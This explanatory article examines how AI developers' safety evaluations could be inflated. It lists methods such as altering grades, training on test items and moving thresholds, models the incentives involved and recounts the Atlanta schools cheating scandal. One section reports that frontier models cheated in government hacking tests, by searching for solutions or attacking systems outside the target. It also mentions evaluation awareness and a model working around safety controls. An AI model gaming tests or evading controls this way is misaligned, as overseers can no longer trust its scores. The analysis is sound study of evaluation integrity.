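# Organizational cheating on AI developers' safety metrics

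## Safety metrics at AI developers and what counts as cheating

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run safety evaluations on each new model before they release it. These evaluations test whether the model can do something dangerous, whether it tends to, and whether the protections around it work. Safety metrics are the numbers and ratings people use to judge how safe a model or its developer is, and they come from these evaluations and from records of things going wrong. The companies run most of the evaluations themselves, on products they want to sell, and a bad result can delay a launch.

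A reported safety result is inflated if it looks better than reality, whether or not anyone intended it to. Organizational cheating is inflation that people in an organization knowingly produce, or that its leaders encourage or deliberately ignore. Schools and carmakers have cheated in this sense on high-stakes tests. Whether AI developers do so is harder to establish, because few outsiders can observe how they produce their results.

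### From the choice of a test to the release decision

To produce and use a safety result, someone has to choose a test, prepare a version of the model, run the test, grade the answers, compare the result with a threshold, write the report and decide whether to release the model. The developer's own staff do most of this work.

To choose a safety test, a developer has to guess how harm might happen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 models (a system card is the report a developer publishes with a model) covers two scenarios for biological and chemical weapons. In one, the model helps a person with basic scientific training make a known weapon. In the other, it replaces the rare specialists a team would need to design a new one. Outside organizations wrote some of the tests, but Anthropic decides which to use and when to retire them. It plans to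 drop a test on getting dangerous DNA orders past screening companies because it doubts the scores show whether the designs would work. For one test set in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI used real conversations that its earlier models had handled poorly.

Many tests have no public version. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks, which are standardized tests with published questions. Those working in industry said their own safety evaluations relied on staged attacks, user logs and user feedback rather than published benchmarks. Five interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they are consistent with the system cards, where many of the tests are the company's own.

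Developers also choose which version of the model to test. They save snapshots during training, and some keep a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. The choice matters because a finished model may refuse a question about viruses, in which case the test doesn't show what it could have answered. Anthropic therefore took several of its biology scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, though that snapshot also refused sometimes.

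Anthropic ran most of the tests for these models in-house and brought in outside testers for some. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside testers until recently often got only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo is an outside tester and has an interest in wider access.

Grading often requires judgment. Anthropic asked experts to rate, from 0 to 4, how much the model helped them plan a catastrophic attack. Two chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Li and colleagues interviewed a benchmark builder who had found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm in their own field. Anthropic also concedes that its automatic grader for the DNA test may fail designs that would work and pass some that would not.

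The developer next compares the result with a threshold, the point at which its rules require a change, such as adding safeguards or delaying a release. The rules are in the developer's safety framework, a published document that says which risks it tests for and what it will do after a bad result. Test scores inform this decision but don't settle it. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On the DNA test, the model met every criterion for one pathogen out of ten, well short of the lowest level of concern. Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed the threshold for helping with known weapons, and applied the matching safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a similar procedure, in which staff decide in advance which scores suggest that a model has reached a threshold, then make "a holistic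 judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Using judgment is reasonable because the tests are rough, but it means that a wish to launch could influence the decision.

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

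The public sees the framework before testing and the system card afterwards. Most of what happens in between stays inside the company, including the tests that staff considered and dropped, the full transcripts, and the arguments over borderline scores. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. A few outsiders will soon see more. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will spend six weeks inside OpenAI starting in December 2026, reading selected internal alignment tests and many transcripts. OpenAI will decide on any request for further access, and Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI keeps for internal use.

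### Four kinds of safety metric

Safety metrics measure different things, and a good result does not always lie in the same direction.

| Kind of metric | What it measures | Result that looks safe | Example from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability test | Whether a model can do harmful things or help people do them | Low score | Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on virology questions with images, where experts average 0.221 |
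| Alignment test | Whether a model tends to act against the wishes of its developer or users, for instance by deceiving them | Low rate of bad behaviour | OpenAI found about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra as in its predecessor, over 54,000 simulated coding tasks |
| Safeguard test | Whether refusals, filters and other protections withstand attack | High score | OpenAI reported that resistance to malicious instructions planted in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79% |
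| Incident count | How often something goes wrong in real use | Low number | Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls, or switching off permission checks, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs |

A model looks safe when it scores high on a safeguard test and low on a dangerous-capability test, so inflating a safety result can mean pushing a score down. A model that refuses every question about pathogens will do well on the safeguard test and also score lower on the dangerous-capability test, although it still has the knowledge and an attacker may find a way to get it. OpenAI therefore treats one attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. Incident counts have a different weakness, since a company that monitors less will also count fewer incidents.

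### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two laws from the 1970s describe what happens to statistics when people use them for control, and writers often conflate the two. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975) that a pattern seen in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once people use it to control something. He was writing about the money supply. Economists had found stable relationships between money and other quantities, such as interest rates, but these broke down when the central bank tried to use them to guide policy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later worded the popular version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

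The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a paper on social programmes, that the more a quantitative indicator counts in decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his cases was a teaching scheme in Texarkana, where contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test scores taught the pupils the answers to particular questions.

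Goodhart's law explains how a safety metric can go wrong even when nobody at the company cheats. Suppose that models which refuse 200 sample requests for dangerous help also tend to refuse other such requests. If a developer trains its model on those 200, the score may become a weaker guide to the model's general behaviour. Organizational cheating falls under Campbell's law, which describes how people distort a number once it matters to them and how this harms the work behind it. For example, a safety team might spend its weeks on the score and neglect the danger.

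### Five ways to inflate a result

A hypothetical developer's safety framework forbids releasing a model that gives usable help with more than 20 of 200 requests about nerve agents. In a fair test, its new model gives usable help with 30.

1. Altering records. After the test, a manager opens the grading file and changes 12 answers from "usable" to "refused". The count is now 18.
2. Building the product to fit the test. Engineers add a filter that switches on when requests arrive in the format of the test and stays off for customers.
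3. Training on the test. Staff put the 200 requests into the training data, each paired with a refusal. The model now refuses all 200 and still answers the same questions in other words.
4. Selecting what to test and report. The team tests five near-final versions, publishes the count of 16 that the best of them achieved, and releases a different one.
5. Cutting tests short or moving thresholds. With the launch two days off, testers try each request once instead of ten times and count 17. Or the executives look at the 30 and raise the limit to 35.

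Only the manager who alters the file puts a false entry in the test log. The filter and the training data produce real scores, but for behaviour that customers will not see. The best of the five versions really scored 16, and the hurried testers really counted 17. An inspector who regraded the model's saved answers would catch the altered grades but could miss the other methods.

### Deception, blindness, bias and error

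The same gap between a published count and the true count can come from different states of mind. For example, the published count might be 18 when the true count is 30. If the manager changed grades they knew were correct, that is deliberate deception.

Wilful blindness is less direct. For example, a director hears that the grading software probably misses harmful answers and tells the team not to look into it until after the launch. In the patent case *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a person to believe that a fact is very probably true and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, so carelessness alone does not qualify.

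In self-serving judgement, people sincerely believe the conclusion that suits them. A grader who wants the launch to go ahead, for example, reads each ambiguous answer as harmless and believes every reading. Safety testing is vulnerable to this because many of its steps call for judgement. On a test of automated influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, saying that models now score too near the top of the test for it to tell them apart and that the people being influenced were simulated. Those are fair reasons for doubt, but a company in a hurry would also use them, and a reader of the system card cannot tell whether Anthropic reached its conclusion from these reasons or chose the reasons to fit the conclusion. Anthropic did publish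 the unfavourable score, and it resolved a similar doubt about known biological weapons against itself.

Wrong numbers most often come from honest error. Nineteen days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised the model's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, saying the evaluation had been misconfigured. Such mistakes can raise or lower a score. If a company's mistakes nearly always make its products look better, or if it corrects only those that lowered its scores, chance alone does not explain the pattern.

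Deliberate deception and wilful blindness by a company's leaders count as organizational cheating. Self-serving judgement and honest error can also inflate a safety metric, but this becomes cheating only if leaders learn of the problem and encourage it or let it stand. The published number looks the same in all these cases. Evidence of intent comes from internal messages, testimony and admissions, and without it a charge of cheating remains an allegation. Safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that even the assessors OpenAI is now letting in will not be able to read the company's internal chat.

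### When the model cheats

Cheating can also refer to what an AI model does by itself during a test. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In its hacking tests, a model has to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system, within set rules. AISI counted it as cheating when a model broke the rules or went outside the bounds of the task, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking a system that was not the target. All five models cheated in some runs, though AISI had not prompted them to. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs per model, from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. These are minimum figures, because the AI monitor that AISI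 used to find the attempts may have missed some. When asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

AISI applies the label without necessarily implying an intent to deceive. NIST, the US government's standards agency, similarly treats a test result as invalid when a model defeats the test writer's purpose, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood. Neither approach depends on knowledge or motive, which determine whether a company has cheated.

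The effect on the result can also differ. A model that cheats on a hacking test appears more capable, and therefore more dangerous, than it is, which is the opposite of what a developer trying to inflate its safety results would want. A model that can recognize a test, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and behaves better because of it would make its developer look good. Neither is organizational cheating if the people at the company do not know about it. If they find out that a model's good score came from a trick and publish the score without a correction, it becomes organizational cheating.

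## Why targets and competition reward inflated results

A developer whose AI model fails a safety test can spend time fixing the model or make the result look better. The choice depends partly on money, and the financial incentives can strongly favor inflating the result.

### Delay or inflate

Take the hypothetical developer described earlier, whose model gave 30 harmful answers about nerve agents when the limit was 20. Say that fixing the model takes *d* days and each day of delay costs *c* dollars. Honesty then costs *c* × *d*. Inflating the result costs *f* dollars to carry out. With probability *p* someone finds out and the company pays a penalty of *L* dollars, so inflation costs *f* + *p* × *L* on average. A company that cared only about money would inflate whenever

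*f* + *p* × *L* < *c* × *d*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the fix takes 30 days at $10 million a day and faking the result costs $5 million. The fix then costs $300 million, which is $295 million more than faking the result. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty is a tenth of the full penalty, so the full penalty must exceed $2.95 billion to deter the company.

| Change to the example | Penalty needed to deter inflation |
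|---|---|
| None | $2.95 billion |
| Chance of detection 1% | $29.5 billion |
| Chance of detection 50% | $590 million |
| Delay of 5 days | $450 million |
| Delay of 90 days | $8.95 billion |
| Delay costs $1 million a day | $250 million |
| Delay costs $50 million a day | $14.95 billion |
| Faking costs $100 million | $2 billion |
| Faking costs $300 million | None |

Making a test harder to fake helps little until faking it costs nearly as much as the delay. Better detection helps much sooner. Actual penalties vary widely. California's AI safety law, SB 53, caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so the company in the example would still come out $294 million ahead if it were certain to be caught once. Volkswagen's emissions scandal cost it more than €30 billion. A loss that large would deter the company in the example unless it thought its chance of getting caught was below about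 1%.

A company that gets caught may have to fix the model anyway, which lowers the necessary penalty to $2.65 billion. But penalties arrive late, which raises the amount needed. If the company pays after five years and values next year's money 10% less than this year's, the penalty has to be about $5 billion. By then, the manager who made the decision may have left with the bonus.

The arithmetic also leaves out that most people dislike lying, and some won't do it whatever they would gain. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022), an economic study of tests that people can cheat, counts this dislike as a deterrent to faking, along with fines and damage to reputation.

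Few companies could fake a result without several employees knowing, and any of them might refuse or talk. If each has an independent 2% chance of exposing the scheme, the chance of detection is 18% when ten people know and 45% when thirty do. AI researchers have shown that they will resign publicly. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) describes how Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a post accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The post, which drew about 170 million views, was about racing to superintelligence, but someone who knew of a faked test could reach the same audience.

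Finally, a company that fakes a test can harm itself even if nobody discovers the fake, because the flaw is still in the product. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the flaw causes the company $100 billion of damage is an expected loss of $100 million, which alone cuts the necessary penalty from $2.95 billion to $1.95 billion. Managers who have convinced themselves that the model is safe will leave this cost out.

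### Effort moves to what people measure

A target can distort a company's work before anyone has a failed test to hide. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs with several tasks, or one task with several aspects, where the employer can measure some much better than others. If pay depends on the measurable part, workers shift time and attention to it from the rest, and they shift more as the incentive gets stronger. An employer who cares about both parts may therefore do better with a flat salary, even when one part can be measured well.

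Their example was the dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests did not cover, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

A safety team faces the same choice. Its engineers can train the model to refuse a known list of attacks, which raises the published score, or they can look for new attacks, which doesn't raise the score and may turn up bad news just before a launch. If bonuses depend on the score, the engineers will spend most of their time on the known list. The score will then become a worse guide to safety, as Goodhart's law predicts, even if everyone reports honestly.

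An article in Education Next about Holmström's work gives the example of every school spending three weeks drilling for the same exam. The ranking of schools may still be right, since all of them gained a similar boost, but pupils have lost three weeks to exercises that teach few lasting skills. In AI safety, the inflated scores are also a problem. A customer choosing between two models might need only a correct ranking, but a rule that forbids releasing a model with more than 20 harmful answers depends on the actual number. If every developer drills its model for the test, all of them can pass with models that should have failed.

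### When readers expect inflation

Readers who suspect inflation can try to correct for it. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, modelled company managers who give up good investments to make current earnings look higher. Investors aren't fooled, because they guess how much the earnings are padded and subtract that amount. Managers still pad their earnings, since investors would subtract the same amount from a manager who didn't.

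Something similar could happen with safety scores. Suppose three companies each block 80% of attacks, and readers know that companies usually add 10 points to their real scores. Two of the companies report 90%, so readers subtract 10 points and correctly conclude that they block 80%. The third honestly reports 80%, and readers wrongly conclude that it blocks 70%. It would have to add 10 points just to be judged accurately. All three therefore have a reason to inflate their scores, but none of them gains anything once they all do. An honest company can avoid being underestimated by proving its score, for instance by letting outsiders repeat the test.

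The correction works only if readers know how much padding to expect. If one company adds 2 points and another adds 20, subtracting 10 from both scores leaves the first too low and the second too high. Perez-Richet and Skreta discuss research by Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik showing that when people differ in how well they can game a measure, their scores reveal more about their skill at gaming and less about what the measure was meant to assess.

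A fixed threshold does not adjust for manipulated results. If the limit is 20 harmful answers, a developer that honestly reports 22 fails, while one that cheats to reduce its count from 30 to 18 passes. Lowering the limit to 10 to compensate for cheating would fail an honest developer with 15.

### Designing a test for people who may cheat

Perez-Richet and Skreta looked for the best test when test-takers can falsify its inputs. In their model, a regulator wants to approve good products and reject bad ones, while each producer wants approval regardless of quality. Producers can make a product look better than it is, at a cost that rises with how much they exaggerate. The regulator knows these costs and commits to the test in advance.

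Suppose models are scored from 0 to 100 for safety, and a model is safe if its true score is at least 60. Approval is worth $300 million to a developer and faking costs $20 million a point, so no developer will fake more than 15 points. If the pass mark is 60, a developer whose model has a true score of 50 will fake 10 points and pass. If the regulator raises the pass mark to 75, a developer whose model has a true score of 59 would have to fake 16 points, and won't, because that would cost $320 million. A developer with a safe model at 65 will still fake 10 points. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification" because the cheating gets a good product approved. The higher pass mark lets through every safe model and no unsafe one, but only if developers whose safe models have true scores below 75 are willing to cheat.

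The regulator's task is harder when faking is cheaper. At $5 million a point, even a pass mark of 100 would not stop a developer whose model deserves 50, since it could buy 50 points for $250 million and come out $50 million ahead. The regulator can remove this incentive by giving a model that scores 50 a one-in-six chance of approval. That chance is also worth $50 million, so the developer gains nothing by faking. Some bad models get through, but fewer than if all their developers cheated. When faking is cheaper still, the best test also has to reject some good models. When faking costs nothing, a test is informative only if the regulator can detect faking.

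Detection improves the test because the regulator can mark a result down in proportion to the signs of manipulation. This requires more grades than "pass" and "fail". A high score might count for less, for example, if an inspector found close copies of the test questions in the training data.

AI developers don't fit this set-up well. They usually write their own safety frameworks, so the company taking the test also chooses the pass mark. Few people would accept a lottery that sometimes releases a model known to help with nerve agents. The result about cheap faking applies better. In the delay example, faking costs $5 million and saves $300 million, so a stricter pass mark would do little to deter the company, and detection would matter more.

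### An experiment on goals and false reports

These theories describe what people would do if they followed their incentives. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, tested whether a target makes real people misreport. In each of seven rounds, they gave 154 undergraduates one minute to make words from seven letters. They told 57 students to do their best and gave 44 a goal of nine words a round, set at the 90th percentile of a pilot group. The other 53 had the same goal and could keep $2 for each round in which they met it.

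The students then checked their own work with a dictionary and recorded whether they had made nine valid words in each round. The researchers left the room, and the students put their workbooks and their claims into separate sealed boxes. Students in the paid group also paid themselves from an envelope of dollar bills. The students didn't know that each of them had received a unique set of letters in an extra final round, which let the researchers match claims to workbooks without learning anyone's name.

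| Group | Students who overstated at least once | Overstated rounds among those with exactly eight valid words |
|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 10.5% | 4 of 27 (15%) |
| Goal, no money | 22.7% | 10 of 29 (34%) |
| Goal with money | 30.2% | 16 of 33 (48%) |

Carelessness does not explain the pattern well. Careless students would have missed their own successes about as often as they invented them. That is roughly what happened in the group without a goal, while students with goals made more errors in their own favour. But only one student in the paid group took money for a round they had admitted failing, and that student took one dollar. Students seem to have needed to make a false claim before they could take money they had not earned.

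Some of these differences are better supported than others. Adding money to the goal made no statistically significant further difference. The effect of an unpaid goal was borderline. The study used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and the effect would have missed the usual 5% standard on a two-sided test. The goals also did not clearly improve performance. The groups averaged 5.46, 5.83 and 6.17 valid words a round, differences that could be due to chance.

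The students cheated most when they were one word short of the goal. This seems to go against the delay calculation, because a model that barely fails should usually need only a short fix, so its developer has less to gain from cheating. But the students couldn't go back and find the missing word, and missing by one had the same consequence as missing by five. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that a small lie is easier to justify and a near miss more painful to admit. Both explanations could apply to a safety team with 21 harmful answers and a limit of 20, particularly if a few of the answers are debatable. The researchers advise managers to watch most closely when employees are near a goal or a deadline.

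The students playing the word game, unlike a company with lawyers, were anonymous and could not be punished, and their false claims hurt no one. Even so, most of them told the truth. Schweitzer and colleagues expected goals to have less effect where other people can see the work. A company's targets, however, last longer than the students' seven minutes. A 2014 experiment by Welsh and Ordóñez linked repeated hard goals to exhaustion, weaker self-control and more cheating. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Do aggressive goals drive unethical behavior?* (2016) describes that work and a case at the US Veterans Health Administration, where leaders under pressure to shorten waiting times created a fake waiting list that met the goal.

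### How competition raises the cost of delay

Competition can raise *c*, the daily cost of waiting in the delay calculation. Even a developer with no rivals loses some sales during a 30-day delay, but one with close rivals may also lose its lead or lose customers for good. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how, once one company cuts its safety testing to release sooner, the others feel they have to do the same.

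The working paper *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this pressure among firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. In the model, arriving first is enormously valuable, and unsafe AGI might cause a catastrophe that hurts everyone. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down.

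They find that if the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe. A simple contest shows why. Let each firm's chance of winning equal its share of the industry's total speed. When one of two equal firms speeds up by 10%, its chance rises from 50% to 52.4%, an improvement of about 5%. When one of five equal firms does so, its chance rises from 20% to 21.6%, an improvement of about 8%. A firm with no rivals gains nothing. (This contest is an illustration and may differ from the one in the paper.)

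Above a certain number of firms, AGI becomes a bad bet even for the firms building it, but they race anyway. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), the Chicago school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The same reasoning may explain why people at AI companies warn about the race while taking part in it. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

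Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the hazard of catastrophe to be worth it. Hazard is a running total of risk, and 0.01 is close to a 1% chance. If one rule slowed all the companies together, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough. A company racing against two others would need 0.083, 33 times as much. Most of the difference, 0.075, comes from the fear of losing the prize to a rival. Another 0.005 arises because each company counts only a third of the hazard it creates.

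Gan's figures are illustrative. He took a 75% chance of catastrophe from a published scenario and set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would put half their computing power into research, which largely determines the 0.075. His work also qualifies the Chicago result. If each new company adds its own risk instead of taking a share of a fixed total, the incentive from the prize is strongest with three companies and weakens as more join. Total risk still rose with each company he added, up to five.

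These models are about speed, so applying them to false reporting is an inference. Safety testing and acting on bad results both take time. A company that publishes an inflated score can move as fast as one that skimped on safety while still appearing careful. Falling behind may strengthen the temptation to inflate scores, since *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that trailing leads to unsafe choices.

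### When competition rewards honesty

Competition can also reward honest testing. Companies don't want an AI system that leaks their files or damages their software, so a developer known for testing honestly could win their business. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) says there may be a profit motive for safe AI if the market or the fear of regulation demands it, but warns that fierce competition may distort developers' calculations of what is profitable. Gan's model leaves out revenue from customers, so it can't show whether customer demand rewards honest testing.

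The penalty in the delay calculation can also include lost reputation. Suppose a company's reputation brings in *R* dollars of extra profit a year and the company would lose it permanently if caught. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that profit is worth 10 × *R* today, so a 10% chance of detection makes the expected loss *R*. The expected loss of reputation alone would outweigh the $295 million gain from cheating if *R* were more than $295 million. A large developer's reputation could well be worth that much a year, but a struggling developer that expects to be out of business in two years would lose far less.

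Reputation best deters inflated results when customers suffer the harm themselves and can trace it to the product. If a coding assistant obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page and deletes a client's data, the client will notice and can switch to a rival, so publishing an inflated score for resistance to such attacks is risky. Reputation gives a developer much less reason to be honest about tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons, although these tests concern the worst outcomes. The victims would mostly be people other than the customers, the disaster may never happen, and if it did, investigators might struggle to show which model had helped. Some customers would even prefer the model that refuses less.

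If customers assume that all developers pad their scores, a scandal at one gives them little reason to switch, and an honest rival gains little from the scandal.

Fear of a shared disaster might also restrain developers, but economists disagree about whether it does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that it has no effect, because the catastrophe would harm every racer equally and so cancels out of each one's decision about when to deploy. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that it can restrain two firms that watch each other and can pause at any time. They race when the danger is low, but when it is high enough, racing is no longer stable and the leading firm stops to let safety research catch up. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on whether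 a firm can see its rival slow down and respond.

Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities for a while, because one can build a lead before the other reacts. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that distrust is even more damaging, since every equilibrium may end in ruin if firms doubt that their rivals are rational. Inflated safety results would plausibly do similar harm, because a developer that can't believe its rival's reports has less reason to wait.

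## Altering results after the test: the Atlanta schools

The most direct way to inflate a result is to change the record after the test. Teachers and principals in Atlanta, Georgia, did this for years with pupils' answer sheets. In August 2010 the state's governor appointed three special investigators, Wilson, Bowers and Hyde, whose 2011 report, *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools*, draws on more than 2,100 interviews. They examined 56 schools and found cheating in 44 of them on the 2009 state test, a multiple-choice exam that helped decide whether a school met federal standards. They concluded that 178 teachers and principals were involved, 82 of whom confessed.

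The investigators concentrated on schools with suspicious answer sheets, so the rate of 44 out of 56 does not apply to the whole district. The 178 also include 38 principals who, in the investigators' view, either took part in the cheating or should have known about it, and failing to notice cheating is a lesser charge than taking part.

### Targets

Atlanta set its own targets on top of the federal ones. Each year district administrators, helped by an outside consultant, drew up targets for every school and grade, and the school board approved them. A school might have to raise the share of pupils "exceeding" the state standard in maths by 3% and cut the share falling short by 2%. Weak schools had to improve by more than strong ones. The district based each target on the scores of the previous year's pupils in the same grade, so a teacher with a weak class might have to beat the scores of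 a stronger class.

If a school met 70% of its targets, every employee, including bus drivers, received a bonus of $50 to $2,000. At a yearly celebration in the Georgia Dome, staff from successful schools sat on the floor and everyone else sat high in the stands. Staff at schools that missed their targets could expect bad evaluations and formal improvement plans, and some lost their jobs. Beverly Hall, who became superintendent in 1999, gave principals three years to meet targets and replaced 90% of them during her tenure. One principal made a teacher with low scores crawl under a table at a staff meeting. Wilson and his colleagues thought the bonuses gave staff little reason to cheat. Most of the pressure came from fear of dismissal and ridicule.

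Cheating also made the next target harder to reach. Suppose 60% of a school's pupils really pass, teaching doesn't improve, and the target rises from there by 3 percentage points a year. Staff would have to fake passes for 3 pupils in every 100 in the first year and 15 in the fifth. An honest principal who then took over would have to report a 15-point drop. An AI developer that inflated one model's score would have a similar problem with the next, because customers expect new models to be at least as safe as old ones.

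### How staff changed the answers

Pupils in third grade and above marked their answers in pencil on a separate sheet. Testing took up to nine days, and the schools kept the sheets during that time.

The investigators found that the principal of Parks Middle School organized the cheating there from 2006. A teacher slit the plastic wrapping on the test booklets with a razor blade, copied the booklets for colleagues and resealed the plastic with a lighter. After pupils had finished, a group of teachers erased wrong answers and filled in right ones. One of them spent an hour or two a day on it. The school's testing coordinator would not have allowed this, so the principal once took him out for a "retirement lunch" while the others worked. A teacher photographed the coordinator's office beforehand so they could put everything back.

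Staff at some schools made transparent answer keys so they could change students' answers faster, and some met on weekends to change them together. Others cheated during the test by pointing to answers or reading them aloud. One child passed even though he sat under his desk and refused to take the test.

### Counting erasures

An erased answer leaves a faint mark that a scanner can detect. For every class in Georgia, the testing company CTB McGraw-Hill counted how many answers someone had changed from wrong to right, and compared the count with the state average for that grade and subject.

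In an invented example, pupils across the state average 2 wrong-to-right changes each on the maths test, so a class of 25 should have about 50. Honest classes vary around that number, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely, is 12.5 changes for a class of this size. The company flagged any class at least three standard deviations above the average, which here means 88 or more changes (50 + 3 × 12.5 = 87.5). A class with 60 changes is only 0.8 standard deviations above average. A class with 200 is 12 above, which is close to the actual average for flagged classes at Parks (11.9), though one Atlanta class was 53 above.

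The investigators put the odds of a class landing three standard deviations from the average by chance at 1 in 370. That figure includes unusually low counts, and for high counts alone the odds are about 1 in 740. Parks had 57 results, one for each class and subject, and 51 of them were flagged, although chance alone would usually produce no flags.

These odds assume that pupils erase independently of one another. A teacher who tells everyone to go back and check their work could raise the whole class's count honestly, so a single flag proves little. The pattern across the state is much harder to explain away:

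| | Schools | Schools with more than 20% of classes flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 90 | 52 | 58% |
| Rest of Georgia | about 1,800 | 54 | 3% |

By the 2010 test, the erasures were in the news and the state had sent monitors to some Atlanta schools. At Parks, the share of flagged classes fell from 89.5% to 4%. Investigators found that the principal of Cook Elementary had coordinated cheating in 2009. The district then moved him to BEST Academy, which had no monitors in 2010 because its 2009 results had not looked suspicious. The share of flagged classes rose from 3.9% to 19.4% at BEST and fell from 40.7% to 5% at Cook, which now had monitors and a different principal. This counts against some principals' suggestion that pupils had become afraid to erase, since frightened pupils would have erased less at both schools.

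Erasure counts do not show who changed the answers, and the investigators found that colleagues had altered answer sheets from some teachers' classes without telling those teachers. The counts also miss cheating in which a teacher reads the answers aloud, because pupils then mark the right answer the first time. But the counts were useful in interviews. An earlier commission set up by the school board sent accountants to question staff without the state's erasure data, and nobody confessed. The special investigators had the data for each class, and they could offer some reassurance because the governor had said that teachers who testified honestly should not face prosecution.

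### Warnings and deniability

The district had received warnings for years. *Deal releases findings of Atlanta school probe* (Office of Governor Nathan Deal, 2011) dates clear warnings to December 2005 and January 2006, when complaints about Parks reached Hall. One letter accused the principal of pressing teachers to cheat on the coming spring test. In May 2006, an investigator hired by the district concluded that someone had coached pupils on the topics of a state writing exam. He said he gave Hall his report at a meeting, and his billing records list her as present. Hall denied being there, and another official who remembered the meeting did not remember seeing her.

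The district took no action over the cheating. That spring, the share of eighth-graders at Parks who passed maths rose from 24% to 86%, and Hall later praised the school as a model.

The investigator said Hall had asked him whether he had "any direct proof" or a confession. She often said she would not believe there had been cheating without direct proof. In a district that punished people for speaking up, complaints could rarely meet that standard. The district's general counsel told Wilson and his colleagues that one of her main duties was to provide Hall with "deniability".

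An episode in 2009 shows how a leader can sign a false statement and still be able to deny knowing it was false. The state had found suspicious erasures on 11 pupils' tests at Deerwood Academy, and the district hired a lawyer to investigate. Officials drafted a letter telling the state that the lawyer had completed her inquiry and found no evidence of cheating. The lawyer told two of them, in person and again by email, that she hadn't finished. Hall signed the letter without the corrections. The special investigators concluded that Hall's deputy knew the letter was false and let her sign it. They also concluded that the head of human resources ordered staff to destroy earlier drafts of the lawyer's report, which she denied.

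The same head of human resources controlled the office that handled internal complaints. Several people who raised concerns came off badly:

- A test monitor wrote on an official form that teachers were pointing to answers. A senior official gave him blank forms and told him to leave that out, because the public could request them. He later reported pupils' claims that another teacher had given them answers. The official accused him of coercing the children, put a reprimand in his file and cleared the teacher.
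- The teacher who had sent two of the complaints about Parks had to move to another school, and the district eventually dismissed her.
- A middle-school principal asked why new pupils arrived with high scores but were several grades behind. His supervisor berated him and later told him that the district no longer needed him. He resigned.

Much of this is the complainants' own testimony, but the earlier commission's accountants had also heard repeatedly from staff who feared losing their jobs if they reported violations.

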